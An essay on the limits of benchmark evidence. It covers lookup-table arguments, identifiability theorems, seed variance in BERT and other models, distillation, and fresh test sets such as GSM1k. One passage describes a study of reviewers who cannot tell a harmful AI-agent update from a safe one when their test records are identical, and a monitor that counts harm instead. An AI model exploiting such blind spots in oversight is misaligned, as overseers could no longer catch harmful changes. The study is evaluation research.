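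Hector Levesque makes a similar argument in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* about a task that is easier to analyse. A person in a room receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and must return their sums with the help of a book. A book with an entry for every list would need 10^200 entries, and Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10^100. If the book had only 10^20 entries, roughly the most he thought anyone could store, the chance of finding a random list in it would be 1 in 10^180. A pamphlet that explains how to add column by column, however, would work for every list. Levesque concludes that anyone who can return all these sums must be adding, perhaps by some unusual method.

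Levesque's argument is convincing for a system that is right on every list, but a test can only show that a system is right on most. Storage limits rule out a complete table, but not a shortcut that works on most cases and fails on the rest. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, insists on distinguishing Block's exhaustive table from any "vaguely imagined set of tricks". Many people who accept Block's argument also assume that clever programmers always have tricks available, and McDermott objects that the table gives them no reason to. Showing that the table is impossible likewise gives no reason to think that the tricks are. Shieber thought he had answered Block, but he left open whether some other argument might show that passing the Turing test is not enough for intelligence.

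### The cooked demo

Shieber's bound holds only if the tester draws the items independently and at random from the whole space of cases, and keeps them secret. For conversation, random drawing is an idealisation, because nobody has a list of all possible conversations. A human judge will also choose later questions based on earlier answers. Shieber pointed out that this can expose a weak system much faster than random questions would, but his formula does not cover questions chosen this way.

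In the network example, the verifier must keep its choice of network secret, because a prover who knows it can answer correctly every time, even if the two networks are identical. The record of such a session looks just like that of an honest one, so an interactive proof convinces only the verifier who asked the questions. Shieber had seen the same problem in demonstrations of language software. If the judge keeps to a line of conversation that the program was built to handle, the transcript looks like a genuine pass. He called this a "cooked demo" and wrote that the only way to be sure a demo isn't cooked is to do the questioning yourself.

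A fixed, published benchmark breaks both conditions. Its creators seldom pick the items at random, and developers can read them before they train a model. The storage argument then no longer rules out memorization, because a program can pass a published test of 1,000 items by storing 1,000 answers. Most developers surely don't rig their results on purpose, but a reader of a published score, like a reader of a transcript, can't check whether the model had met the items before or whether they favoured what it does well.

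An anonymous reviewer of Shieber's paper objected that the same could be said of published science, since few readers repeat the experiments. Shieber agreed, and answered that people trust scientific papers largely because wrong results fail to replicate and faked ones are occasionally discovered. The nearest equivalent for a benchmark is a new test on items that the model's developers could not have seen.

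### Two ways to add

Even when a tester meets all of Shieber's conditions, a perfect score doesn't show whether a system calculates its answers or looks them up. Suppose a tester draws 200 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999 at random, keeps them secret until the test and asks two systems for the sums. Both systems score 200 out of 200, but one adds column by column from the right and carries, while the other looks up each sum in a table of all 1,000,000 possible pairs.

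Shieber's conclusion that a system gets more than half of the population right is true of both systems, since each gets all of it right. Another 200 items of this kind would not distinguish them, and neither would the full million. A single four-digit item, such as 1,000 + 1, would, because the table has no entry for it. Storage limits don't rule out a table for three-digit numbers, since a million sums fit into about two megabytes. They start to matter as the numbers get longer, because a table for pairs of n-digit numbers needs about 10^(2n) entries. Levesque estimates that all the sums of two ten-digit numbers might just be storable, but he would still not say that a person who had memorised them knew how to add.

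Whether the table has the capacity depends on the range of cases the task covers. It has the capacity to add numbers up to 999, but not to add numbers in general. Levesque points out that, strictly speaking, his pamphlet teaches only how to add lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. We credit its reader with knowing how to add because the method extends to longer lists and longer numbers with hardly any change. The column adder deserves the same credit, but someone who has seen only its 200 right answers has no more reason to credit it than to credit the table.

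A third system might add correctly except when both numbers end in 7. It is wrong on 1% of the pairs but still has about a 13% chance (0.99^200) of scoring 200 out of 200. The tester would need 299 items to bring that chance below 5%, and 459 to bring it below 1%. At the usual 95% confidence level, a perfect score on 200 items rules out only error rates above about 1.5%. This system is also small, so it can't be ruled out on the grounds of storage. A tester who suspected a problem with sevens could expose it with one item, 7 + 7.

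### When a test can tell systems apart

The items 1,000 + 1 and 7 + 7 are useful because the systems in question give different answers to them. *Beyond Local Accuracy* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) states the general condition as a theorem. The theorem concerns a finite list of candidate *policies*, which are complete rules assigning outputs to inputs, and a property that only some of them have. A tester can tell from the test results whether a policy has the property if and only if no policy with the property gives the same answers to all the test items as a policy without it. Statisticians say that such a test *identifies* the property.

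To prove this, suppose first that two policies on the list differ in the property but give the same answers. Any method of judging from the answers must reach the same verdict on both, so it will be wrong about one of them. If the list contains no such pair, all the policies on it that fit a given set of answers have the same value of the property, and the tester can check what that value is. Adding more items of the same kind makes a score more precise, but it cannot separate policies that answer every item of that kind alike. In the addition example, suppose the list contains the column adder and the table, and the property is the ability to add numbers of any length. No test made up of numbers below 1,000 can identify that property, because both policies give the same answers on every such test.

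*Position* (2026) applies the same condition to AI agents. If two agents succeed equally often but one is more robust, their success rate does not show how robust each one is. The paper recommends analysing agents' steps as well as counting their successes, since two agents can reach the same result in different ways.

### Seven policies for a logic puzzle

Luo and colleagues applied their theorem to logic puzzles. Each puzzle consists of some facts and if-then rules, followed by a statement that may be true, false or unknown. A separate program works out the right answer. The team wanted to know whether a system changes its answer when the right answer changes and keeps it otherwise, so they made two edited versions of each puzzle, one with a real change, which alters the right answer, and one with a harmless change, which doesn't.

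They also varied two features of the format. The letters A, B and C can be matched to the three answers in six ways, and a tester can either have the model write a letter or check which letter the model assigns the highest probability. With three versions of the puzzle, that makes 36 combinations.

The team then defined seven policies. Only the ideal one has the property in all 36 combinations. The table shows which step exposes each of the other six when a tester starts with original puzzles, one labelling and written answers. The tester then adds real changes, harmless changes, the second way of reading answers and the other labellings, in that order.

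| Policy | What it does | What first exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal updater | Follows real changes and ignores harmless ones, in every format | Nothing |
| Inertia | Repeats its original answer after any edit | Real changes |
| Fixed label | Always gives the same letter | Real changes |
| Scoring-only success | Succeeds only when the tester reads probabilities | Real changes |
| Any-edit reactor | Changes its answer after any edit | Harmless changes |
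| Written-answer failure | Fails when it has to write a letter | Second way of reading answers |
| Labelling shortcut | Follows real changes only under some labellings | Other labellings |

(Luo and colleagues describe the scoring-only success and the written-answer failure in almost the same words, but treat them as separate policies.)

With only the original puzzles, one labelling and one way of reading the answer, all seven policies give the same right answer, so a perfect score on ordinary items cannot distinguish the ideal updater from a system that ignores every edit. With all 36 combinations, the test distinguishes all seven policies from one another. If the tester removes any one of the four additions, at least one faulty policy again becomes indistinguishable from the ideal.

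The tester does not need all 36 combinations. For this list of policies, two items are enough, whereas no number of original puzzles would be. One item is a puzzle with a real change and a written answer, and the other is a puzzle with a harmless change whose answer the tester reads from the probabilities. The first detects inertia, for example, and the second detects the any-edit reactor. Only 26 of the 36 possible choices of labellings for such a pair work. Luo and colleagues found these pairs without running a model, because they had written the policies themselves and could calculate every answer.

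### The gap in two real models

The same team tested two real models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which were small even then. They used 48 sets of puzzles that covered all six possible changes of answer, such as from true to false or from false to unknown. Accuracy on the original puzzles was 0.620, but the models got the original right, followed the real change and ignored the harmless one at a rate of only 0.324. Another 24 sets with a different vocabulary gave similar figures, 0.646 and 0.331.

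The second figure in each pair was bound to be lower, because it counts only cases where the model also got the original right. Suppose a model had a 62% chance of solving the original puzzle and an independent 62% chance of solving the changed one, and never reacted to a harmless change. Its combined rate would be about 38%. Much of the gap could therefore come from ordinary mistakes adding up. The result supports the claim that accuracy on original puzzles is a poor estimate of how well a model responds to changes, but it is weak evidence that these models rely on any particular shortcut.

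In a pilot study with 24 sets of puzzles, models that had answered an original puzzle correctly kept their answer after a harmless change 91.8% of the time, but updated it after a change that altered the right answer only 16.8% of the time. These results point more clearly to a specific fault, which looks a lot like inertia, but a model that avoided answering "unknown" would have produced much the same figures, because "unknown" was always the right answer after the second kind of change.

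The two kinds of edit also differed in form. A real change replaced a fact that the answer depended on, while a harmless change added an unrelated fact. The models may therefore have responded to whether a fact was replaced or added, and not to the edit's logical effect. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that their figures apply to other tasks or models.

### Which systems belong on the list

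The two-item test works only for the seven policies on the list. An eighth policy that stored the right answers to those two items and behaved like inertia everywhere else would pass. Luo and colleagues accept that more policies may require more items. But for any finite test, however long, a lookup table containing only its answers would pass.

*The Evaluation Trap* (2026) proposes that a benchmark fails if "a system lacking the target mechanism can satisfy it". Taken literally, this standard would fail every benchmark with a fixed set of items, because a table of the answers can pass any such benchmark. The standard is useful only if the tester can first dismiss some systems as too unlikely to consider.

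Shieber's argument can be read as a way of doing this. The complete table of conversations comes off the list because it is too large to exist physically, and the table of test answers comes off because the items are secret. That leaves systems of a feasible size that have not seen the items, including good general methods and rules that fail on some kinds of case. To shorten the list further, a tester needs either new kinds of items or information about how the system works and how its developers trained it.

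Without such evidence, a tester may do better to give no verdict. In *Post-Audit Mirage*, Behera and Payal (2026) calculate a minimum error rate for testers who give one anyway. They imagine a reviewer deciding whether to approve or block an update to an AI agent, where a safe update and a harmful one would produce identical test records. The reviewer approves with probability p, blocks with probability q and abstains with probability r. These probabilities are the same for both updates because the records are identical. Approving the harmful update is a mistake, and so is blocking the safe one. Since p + q = 1 − r, at least one of these mistakes has a probability of (1 − r)/2 or more. For example, a reviewer who abstains 20% of the time will be wrong about one of the two updates at least 40% of the time.

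Behera and Payal describe the principle as standard, and their contribution is a benchmark built around it. They constructed 272 pairs of simulated updates, each with one safe and one harmful update whose records were identical over 50 rounds. Nine decision rules that used only those records had to make the same decisions about both updates in every pair, and they did. Because the researchers made the records identical on purpose, the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in practice. They also tried a monitor that counted actual harm after each update, separately for each group of users. With 20,000 attempted observations per run, it judged each of the 544 updates correctly in at least 16 of 20 simulated runs.

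## Models with equal scores that behave differently elsewhere

A neural network usually starts with random numbers and is trained on examples in a random order. A number called the random seed determines both. Repeating the training with another seed produces a different model, even with the same data and method. Researchers can therefore check whether real models tie on one test and differ on another, as the column adder and the table of sums do. They train many copies with different seeds, confirm that the copies score about the same on a benchmark, and then give all of them a different kind of test.

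### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). The training examples came from the MNLI dataset, in which "Finally she turned back to him" entails "She turned to him", and "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". The right answer is "neutral" when the premise is about living in Carrollton and the hypothesis is that the speaker has a house there.

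Every copy started from the same BERT model, pre-trained on a large amount of ordinary text. The researchers added a new final layer to output the answer, then trained the whole model on MNLI. The copies differed only in that layer's starting weights and the order of the training examples. The researchers tested the copies on MNLI's development set, 9,815 items produced by the same process as the training items but not used in training.

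All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They also tended to succeed and fail on the same items. All of them were right on 6,526 items and all were wrong on 526, and two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. These results alone gave little reason to prefer one copy to another.

The researchers then tested the copies on HANS, which is designed to detect shortcuts. One shortcut is word overlap, or answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. It gives the right answer for "She turned to him", but it fails when the premise is "The lawyer visited the doctor" and the hypothesis is "The doctor visited the lawyer", because the words are the same but the premise does not entail the hypothesis. HANS includes both pairs where the shortcut is right and pairs where it is wrong. It counts "neutral" and "contradiction" as the same answer,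 so guessing would score 50%.

Every copy scored between 93% and 98% on examples where word overlap gave the right answer. The table shows their scores on examples where it gave the wrong answer.

| What the test changes | Example of a hypothesis that does not follow | Lowest copy | Average | Highest copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object | The senators mentioned the artist → The artist mentioned the senators | 0% | 19% | 66% |
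| Noun after a preposition | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors → The doctors saw the manager | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Noun in a relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised → The author saw the judge | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Joined nouns | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge → The athlete saw the judge | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive verb | The student was stopped by the doctor → The student stopped the doctor | 0% | 1% | 4% |

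On sentences with swapped subjects and objects, accuracy ranged from 0.0%, for a copy that followed the shortcut every time, to 66.2%. The copies therefore relied on the same shortcut to very different degrees, and their MNLI scores didn't reflect this difference. The experiment doesn't compare a copy that understands English syntax with one that doesn't, because even the best copy did only modestly better than guessing on sentences that people find easy.

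The shortcut can't have lowered MNLI scores much, presumably because few items there contradict it. One of the 526 items that every copy missed does contradict it. Its premise describes a man who leaves Whitebelly behind and borrows Gray Cloud, and its hypothesis swaps the two names.

McCoy and colleagues think that many settings of a network fit the MNLI training data about equally well, and that which one a training run reaches depends on chance. As remedies, they suggest models with stronger built-in preferences and training data that covers more kinds of sentences. They also expected copies to vary more if each were pre-trained separately, which they had not tried.

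### Underspecification

A large team, mostly at Google, did try it the following year, as part of a study of the same problem in several fields. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process *underspecified* if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data. This is harmless if those models also behave alike on other cases. If they don't, a developer can't tell from a high score which of them will work in practice.

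Their simplest example comes from epidemiology. Early in an epidemic almost everyone can still catch the disease, so infections grow at a daily rate of about

β − 1/D,

where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days for which a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal this difference but not β and D separately. A transmission rate of 0.3 with 10 infectious days gives growth of 0.2 per day, and so does a rate of 0.4 with 5 infectious days. The two fit the early data equally well. But the standard equations predict that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and about 15% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues show fits whose predicted peaks are orders of magnitude apart. Epidemiologists deal with this by bringing in other knowledge, such as how long patients actually stay infectious.

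Some shortcuts have a cause other than underspecification. In a skin cancer study that the team cites, doctors had drawn on the skin around lesions they thought were cancerous, and the model learned to rely on the ink. The ink helped the model classify lesions in that dataset, so training with another seed would probably produce the same fault, and a model that ignored the ink would score lower. When the cause is underspecification, identical training produces models with different faults, and a model without a given fault could score just as well.

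The team looked for underspecification by training copies of a model that differed only in small ways, usually the random seed, and running *stress tests* on them. Some tests compare performance across groups within the test set, such as patients with different skin types. Others alter the whole test set, for instance by blurring every image. A third kind changes one item at a time to check whether the output changes when it shouldn't.

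In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The copies averaged 75.9% on the usual test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The standard deviation was much smaller on other tests, at 0.3 points when the researchers changed the brightness and 0.2 points on ObjectNet, which shows familiar kinds of object in varied settings. But two copies typically gave different answers for half of the ObjectNet images, compared with 16% of the ImageNet images.

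For language, the team pre-trained a larger version of BERT five times from scratch and trained each of the five models on MNLI 20 times. The resulting 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on MNLI, but their accuracy on HANS again varied widely. The correlation between the two was only 0.07, so picking the best scorer on MNLI would have been a poor way to find the best one on HANS. MNLI scores were more closely related to accuracy on misspelled sentences, with a correlation of about 0.4.

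The team also trained the same five models to work out which of two people a pronoun refers to, and their accuracy ranged from 96.0% to 96.5%. It then tested them on sentences that identify one of the people only by profession, such as a doctor or a nurse, and in which the grammar makes clear who the pronoun refers to. The models' preferences still correlated with the share of women in each profession, with coefficients from 0.26 to 0.51 depending on the seeds.

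The medical results matter more in practice but are statistically less clear. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on 287 images from a new type of camera than on the ordinary test. The small number of images would not easily explain the difference by itself (p = 0.007). For a model that classifies skin conditions, the team checked four skin types and found unexpectedly large variation in just one (p = 0.03), a result they call exploratory.

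The researchers also examined a model that uses hospital records to predict kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. Doctors often order extra blood tests for patients who worry them, so a model could learn from when tests are ordered as well as from their results. The researchers trained fifteen versions, using five random seeds for each of three network designs, and these scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on the main accuracy measure. When they shifted the times in the records and removed blood tests that were not needed for the diagnosis, the scores fell and varied more. These alterations changed the decisions of two versions that differed only in their seed, but mostly for different patients or at different times. However, a model trained without timestamps did just as well on the ordinary test, so a good score did not require the timing cue.

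A single pair of copies is enough to show that a score on MNLI does not determine how a model handles swapped subjects and objects. The copies come close to a real case of Luo and colleagues' theorem, although their answers on MNLI were only nearly the same. These experiments don't show how often this happens in frontier models. BERT learned one task from one dataset, while a frontier model trains on far more varied text, which surely includes many sentences that the word-overlap shortcut gets wrong. Training a frontier model 100 times to compare the copies would also be prohibitively expensive.

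The 2020 study's closest evidence about scale comes from BiT, a much larger image model first trained on another huge image collection. Thirty copies averaged 86.2% on ImageNet. The standard deviation of their accuracy on pixelated images was 0.8 points, a third of ResNet-50's, but on images with altered contrast it was 1.9 points, more than twice ResNet-50's. Greater scale and more data improved accuracy on both tests but did not consistently make the copies more alike.

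### When a difference between copies is only noise

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, found that changing the seed mostly does not change a model's quality on new cases that resemble the training data. He trained a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, changing only the seed. The average score was 94.42%, and the luckiest copy beat the unluckiest by 1.4 percentage points. For most of the benchmark's history, the best two methods had been less than one point apart.

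Jordan divided the 10,000 test images into two halves to check whether the copies that did well on one half also did well on the other, as they should if some copies were really better. The top quarter of copies on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. After removing the noise from using a limited number of images, he estimated that the copies' true accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.033 points. A developer who trained the network many times and kept the highest scorer would have gained almost nothing.

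The scores vary because each copy is uncertain about some images and gets them right or wrong almost independently. For example, 36.2% of copies were right on one image and 60.7% were right on another. If these events were independent, 21.97% of copies should have been right on both, and the actual figure was 21.83%. For tests with two possible answers, Jordan derived a simple approximation,

variance of the score ≈ e/(2n),

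where e is the average error rate and n is the number of items. With an error rate of 10% and 1,000 items, copies of equal quality would have scores with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. The formula assumes that the true accuracies hardly differ, and that the copies' votes are well calibrated. If 30% of copies call each image in some group a cat, for instance, about 30% of those images should really be cats.

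These results support the held-out principle and don't undermine the BERT experiment, which tested sentences unlike most of the training data. Jordan also found real differences when the test images were unlike the training images. Among 1,000 copies of an ImageNet classifier, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 points on the usual kind of photograph and 0.257 points on sketches. The figure for sketches is more than seven times as large, but still far below the 66-point range on swapped subjects and objects. Copies can differ a lot or very little on unusual cases, depending on how those cases are unusual.

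Unstable training was the other exception. Jordan trained two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation of true accuracy across runs was 0.21 points for the smaller version and 2.08 points for the larger one. McCoy and colleagues used the smaller version, and all their copies did well on MNLI, so failed training runs can't explain their result.

### Seeds in 2026

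Recent experiments have found both close agreement and large differences between language models trained with different seeds. In *From Parallels to Divergence*, Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) studied how models learn phrases such as "John's destruction of the city", in which a noun describes an event. They constructed 96 artificial languages with different grammars and trained three small models from scratch on each, changing only the seed. They then tested the models on 34 features of grammar, using pairs of sentences in which one was grammatical and the other was not. A model passed an item if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

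The three models mostly agreed. For each feature in each language, the researchers converted accuracy into a learning score between 0 and 1 and took the difference between the best and worst seed. The median difference was 0.020 and the mean was 0.061, which suggests many small disagreements and a few larger ones. The agreement may look slightly better than it was, because the learning score shrinks differences near or below chance. These models had also seen most of the tested constructions in training, whereas HANS concentrates on sentences that MNLI probably gives a model little reason to handle correctly. Seeds may well disagree mainly on sentences that the training data doesn't teach a model to handle.

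An overall score can also be stable across random seeds while a more specific result varies. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares three-billion-parameter models that first trained on an artificial language with models that skipped this stage, using three seeds for each. Without the stage, average scores on a range of tasks were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, and the stage improved them by 1.7 to 1.9 points. But its effect on a test of English grammar ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, depending on the seed. With only one seed, the researchers could have concluded either that the stage helped grammar or that it hurt.

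In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained models to reason in Greek. They had spent several weeks trying to improve accuracy with better data before they repeated one training run with different seeds. The three resulting models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on 1,000 Greek questions. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or training method they had measured. It also exceeded the usual error bar for a test of this size, which they put at 3.4 points either way. That error bar reflects only the choice of questions.

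The weak copy did poorly partly because it left out the requested final line in 41% of its answers, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. Its score on logic questions fell to 35.6%, about 20 points below theirs. The researchers found that a single change of seed cut a model's accuracy on true statements from 84.7% to 17.3%, because it answered "unknown" instead. They interpret this as a change in the model's readiness to commit to an answer rather than a loss of reasoning ability. That seems plausible, but a user who needed the right answer would not have got it either way.

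Three runs are too few to say how often such a collapse happens. Assuming the standard deviation is 4.4 points, Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that they would need about 40 runs of each method to detect a difference of 3.2 points reliably, which was more than they could run. Their results may vary unusually widely. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents tried to improve a model with four billion parameters, most standard deviations across three training seeds were between one and three points, though one reached 6.9.

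Training noise affects claims about methods more than claims about a particular model. A company that releases one copy can measure that copy, and a customer doesn't need to know how other copies would have scored. But a researcher who says that a new dataset improves reasoning implies that it would do so again if someone repeated the training. Sometimes the instability is easy to see. *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction* (2026) reports that a method for discovering grammar succeeded completely with some random seeds and failed almost completely with others, on the measure it was meant to improve. The instability was harder to see in the BERT copies because it didn't show up on the usual test.

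### Models made to match other models

Developers also compress models, for instance by storing their parameters less precisely, to make versions that are supposed to match the originals but cost less to run. *Accuracy Is Not All You Need* (Dutta et al., 2024) reports that compressed models can keep the original's accuracy while changing many of its answers. Suppose the original gets 80 of 100 questions right. If the compressed version gets six of those 80 wrong but six of the other 20 right, both score 80%, even though 12 results have changed. A customer who tested both models on the six questions that only the original gets right would notice the difference.

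Another approach is to train a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. In 2023, developers did this with conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examines these imitation models. Before this training, the smaller models often failed to follow instructions. Afterwards they followed them, and human raters often judged their replies as good as ChatGPT's or better. The researchers say they were initially surprised by the quality.

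People who read a few replies thought the imitation models matched ChatGPT, but the models fell short on tasks chosen to measure particular skills. When the researchers added more imitation data, scores on several benchmarks hardly improved and some fell, while starting from a larger base model raised scores steadily. The researchers concluded that the imitation models still lacked much of ChatGPT's underlying ability. In this case, benchmarks were better evidence of ability than readers' general impressions.

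Since then, developers have increasingly trained models on the step-by-step reasoning of stronger ones, a form of *distillation*. The Greek models are a recent case. Most of their reasoning examples came from two commercial frontier models, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos kept only examples with a correct final answer. The training did not improve accuracy on the Greek questions, where the best of 15 trained versions scored 76.5% and the original model scored 77.2%.

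Despite these nearly equal scores, the models behaved very differently after training. The original models never reasoned in Greek, even when the question was in Greek (0 of 1,000 cases), so a user who knew only Greek could not check how they had reached an answer. After training, the models reasoned in the language of the question about 98% of the time. But when a user explicitly asked them to think in English, they did so less than half the time, and 24% of their answers now failed to follow the requested format. Further training with automatic rewards for correct answers cut this failure rate to 2.5%. Both researchers work for the company that released the models, but they report the failures as openly as the improvement.

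The evidence on mathematics is more favourable to distillation. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested small reasoning models under the same conditions. Some had trained on worked reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. Others had trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and whatever earns a reward is strengthened. The models trained on worked reasoning kept their gains across benchmarks, while the scores of those trained by reinforcement learning dropped sharply on the 2025 AIME problems. So training on another model's outputs can give a model more than a convincing style. One likely reason is that worked reasoning shows how to solve a problem, which ordinary chat replies often don't. The small models had also started from good base models, in several cases ones already specialised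 in mathematics.

The same study gives a reason to be cautious about any claim that two reasoning models have equal scores. These models generate text partly at random, so a single model can score differently each time it is tested. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each, the standard deviations between runs were 5 to 15 percentage points. The variation was largest on the smallest tests. The 2024 AIME set has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Many of the improvements developers had reported from reinforcement learning were smaller than this variation. The researchers recommend averaging at least ten runs, which makes a tie between two models more believable.

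## New tests written to the old recipe

A tester who doubts a benchmark score can build a second benchmark by the same procedure and give both to the same models. If the models score about as well on the new items, their success carries over to other items from the test distribution. If they score worse, the old scores may have been inflated, or the new items may be harder. Much of the effort in these studies goes into telling these two explanations apart.

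### New photographs for ImageNet and CIFAR-10

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new tests for the image benchmarks ImageNet and CIFAR-10, after researchers had spent almost ten years tuning models on the old ones. They went back to the original sources, which for ImageNet meant photographs uploaded to Flickr in roughly the same period. They paid online workers to pick out the photographs that showed the right kind of object, using instructions close to the originals. The new ImageNet test had 10,000 images, and the new CIFAR-10 test had 2,000.

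Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. With five guesses allowed per image, it fell from 96% to 90%, about the level of the best model in 2013.

The ranking hardly changed. The first-placed ImageNet model came third on the new images and the fourth came first, with practically equal scores. AlexNet, a much older network, was 64th both times. A straight line predicts the new ImageNet scores well:

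new score ≈ 1.11 × old score − 20.2.

To explain the fall, the researchers split it into three parts. Let A be a model's accuracy over the population behind the old test, and A′ its accuracy over the population behind the new one. Then

old score − new score = (old score − A) + (A − A′) + (A′ − new score).

The difference between A′ and the new score is sampling error, at most about one point on 10,000 images. The old score exceeds A if years of tuning have fitted the models to the old test images. A exceeds A′ if the new population is harder.

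Each extra point on the old test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. If tuning were the main cause of the drop in scores, later models should have gained less on the new images, because their developers had the most chances to adapt to the old ones. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the drop to harder images, though they acknowledge that tuning might have inflated every model's score by the same amount, which their comparison could not detect.

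They also sketch a model in which harder images lower every score and leave the order alone. Each image has a difficulty τ, each classifier has a skill s, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy is

Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)).

Raising μ lowers every classifier's accuracy, but more skilled classifiers still score higher. The formula fits the published CIFAR-10 figures closely. The seven models in the paper's summary lost between 2.9 and 12.5 points of accuracy, but if we convert their accuracies back to the quantity inside Φ, all seven lost between 0.42 and 0.48. We would expect this if the new images were harder by the same amount for every model. Recht and colleagues offer the formula only as an illustration. It also assumes that one number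 captures a model's skill, so under the formula the models' ranking could not have changed.

Accuracy depended heavily on how the researchers chose the images. They made three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool, all with correct labels. Compared with the original test, models scored 2.1 points higher on the version made of the images workers had selected most often, 3.2 points lower on a version with a looser cut-off, and 11.8 points lower on the version that came closest to the original's selection rate. The 14-point gap between the easiest and hardest versions is about as wide as the gap between the best and worst networks since AlexNet.

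But this doesn't fully explain the fall. On average, workers selected images in the version with the 11.8-point drop 73% of the time and images in the original test 71% of the time, so by this measure the two were about equally easy. The researchers could not say what made the new images harder. On CIFAR-10, people were about as accurate on the new images as on the old ones. The models had therefore learned something narrower than a person's ability to recognise a frog or a truck, even though the new photographs came from the same source.

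Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, instead made a dataset as unlike ImageNet as possible while keeping its size. They trained the main network designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in exactly the same order as they had on ImageNet. This is good evidence that progress on ImageNet reflected better methods, but it is not evidence about how any one trained model would handle unfamiliar images, because every network was first trained on the new data.

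### New word problems for GSM8K

Language models pose a further difficulty because their training data may include the test. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, studied GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Their new test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems that people wrote without help from a language model, whereas researchers made GSM-Symbolic by changing the names and numbers in existing problems. In one GSM1k problem, Lee has bought 6 shares at $40 each and wants to make $24, and the task is to find the price he needs per share.

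The team, at the data company Scale AI, took care to match GSM8K's difficulty. Writers saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones with a set number of steps. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded any problem whose answers disagreed. Of the first 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed. The team later dropped more problems so that the answers would be about as large as GSM8K's.

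Two checks with people suggest that the new problems closely matched the old ones. Given four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, they solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new problems were, if anything, slightly easier. Two language models that predate GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

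Some models scored as much as 8 points lower on GSM1k. Almost all sizes and versions of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, and the Yi and Gemma families showed the same pattern more weakly. Scores hardly fell for the strongest models of the time, including those in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, and some Claude models improved.

A model whose score fell could still be able to do the mathematics. Phi-2 lost 6 points, so its GSM8K score had overstated its ability, but it still solved over half of the new problems, which it could not have seen. Llama 2 70B, which is more than 25 times the size of Phi-2, solved about as many.

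Zhang and colleagues consider two reasons why the strongest models' scores fell little, if at all. The developers may have removed test items from the training data more carefully, or the models may have learned enough arithmetic that seeing the items made no difference. The researchers favour the second because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not fall, and its developer is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. This is plausible, but the best models had reported scores above 95% on GSM8K, where memorised answers can add only a few points. A small fall from such a high score is therefore weaker evidence of general ability than a small fall from the middle of the scale.

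The team checked for contamination by measuring the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test items. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops in score, with a rank correlation of 0.36. But Math-Shepherd, a Mistral model with extra training in mathematics, had one of the largest drops without assigning the text an especially high probability, and the Llemma models' scores hardly dropped even though their training data included a few GSM8K items. Scores can evidently rise without the items leaking, for instance when developers train on similar problems or release whichever version of a model does best on the benchmark.

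### Fresh and secret items since 2025

GSM1k's creators promised to publish it by June 2025 at the latest, so it can no longer serve as a secret test for current models. LiveCodeBench instead keeps collecting programming problems and records their dates, so a tester can use only those that appeared after a model's training (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*). The AIME competition also produces new problems each year, though not for the purpose of testing models. Hochlehnert and colleagues used the 2025 set to retest small reasoning models.

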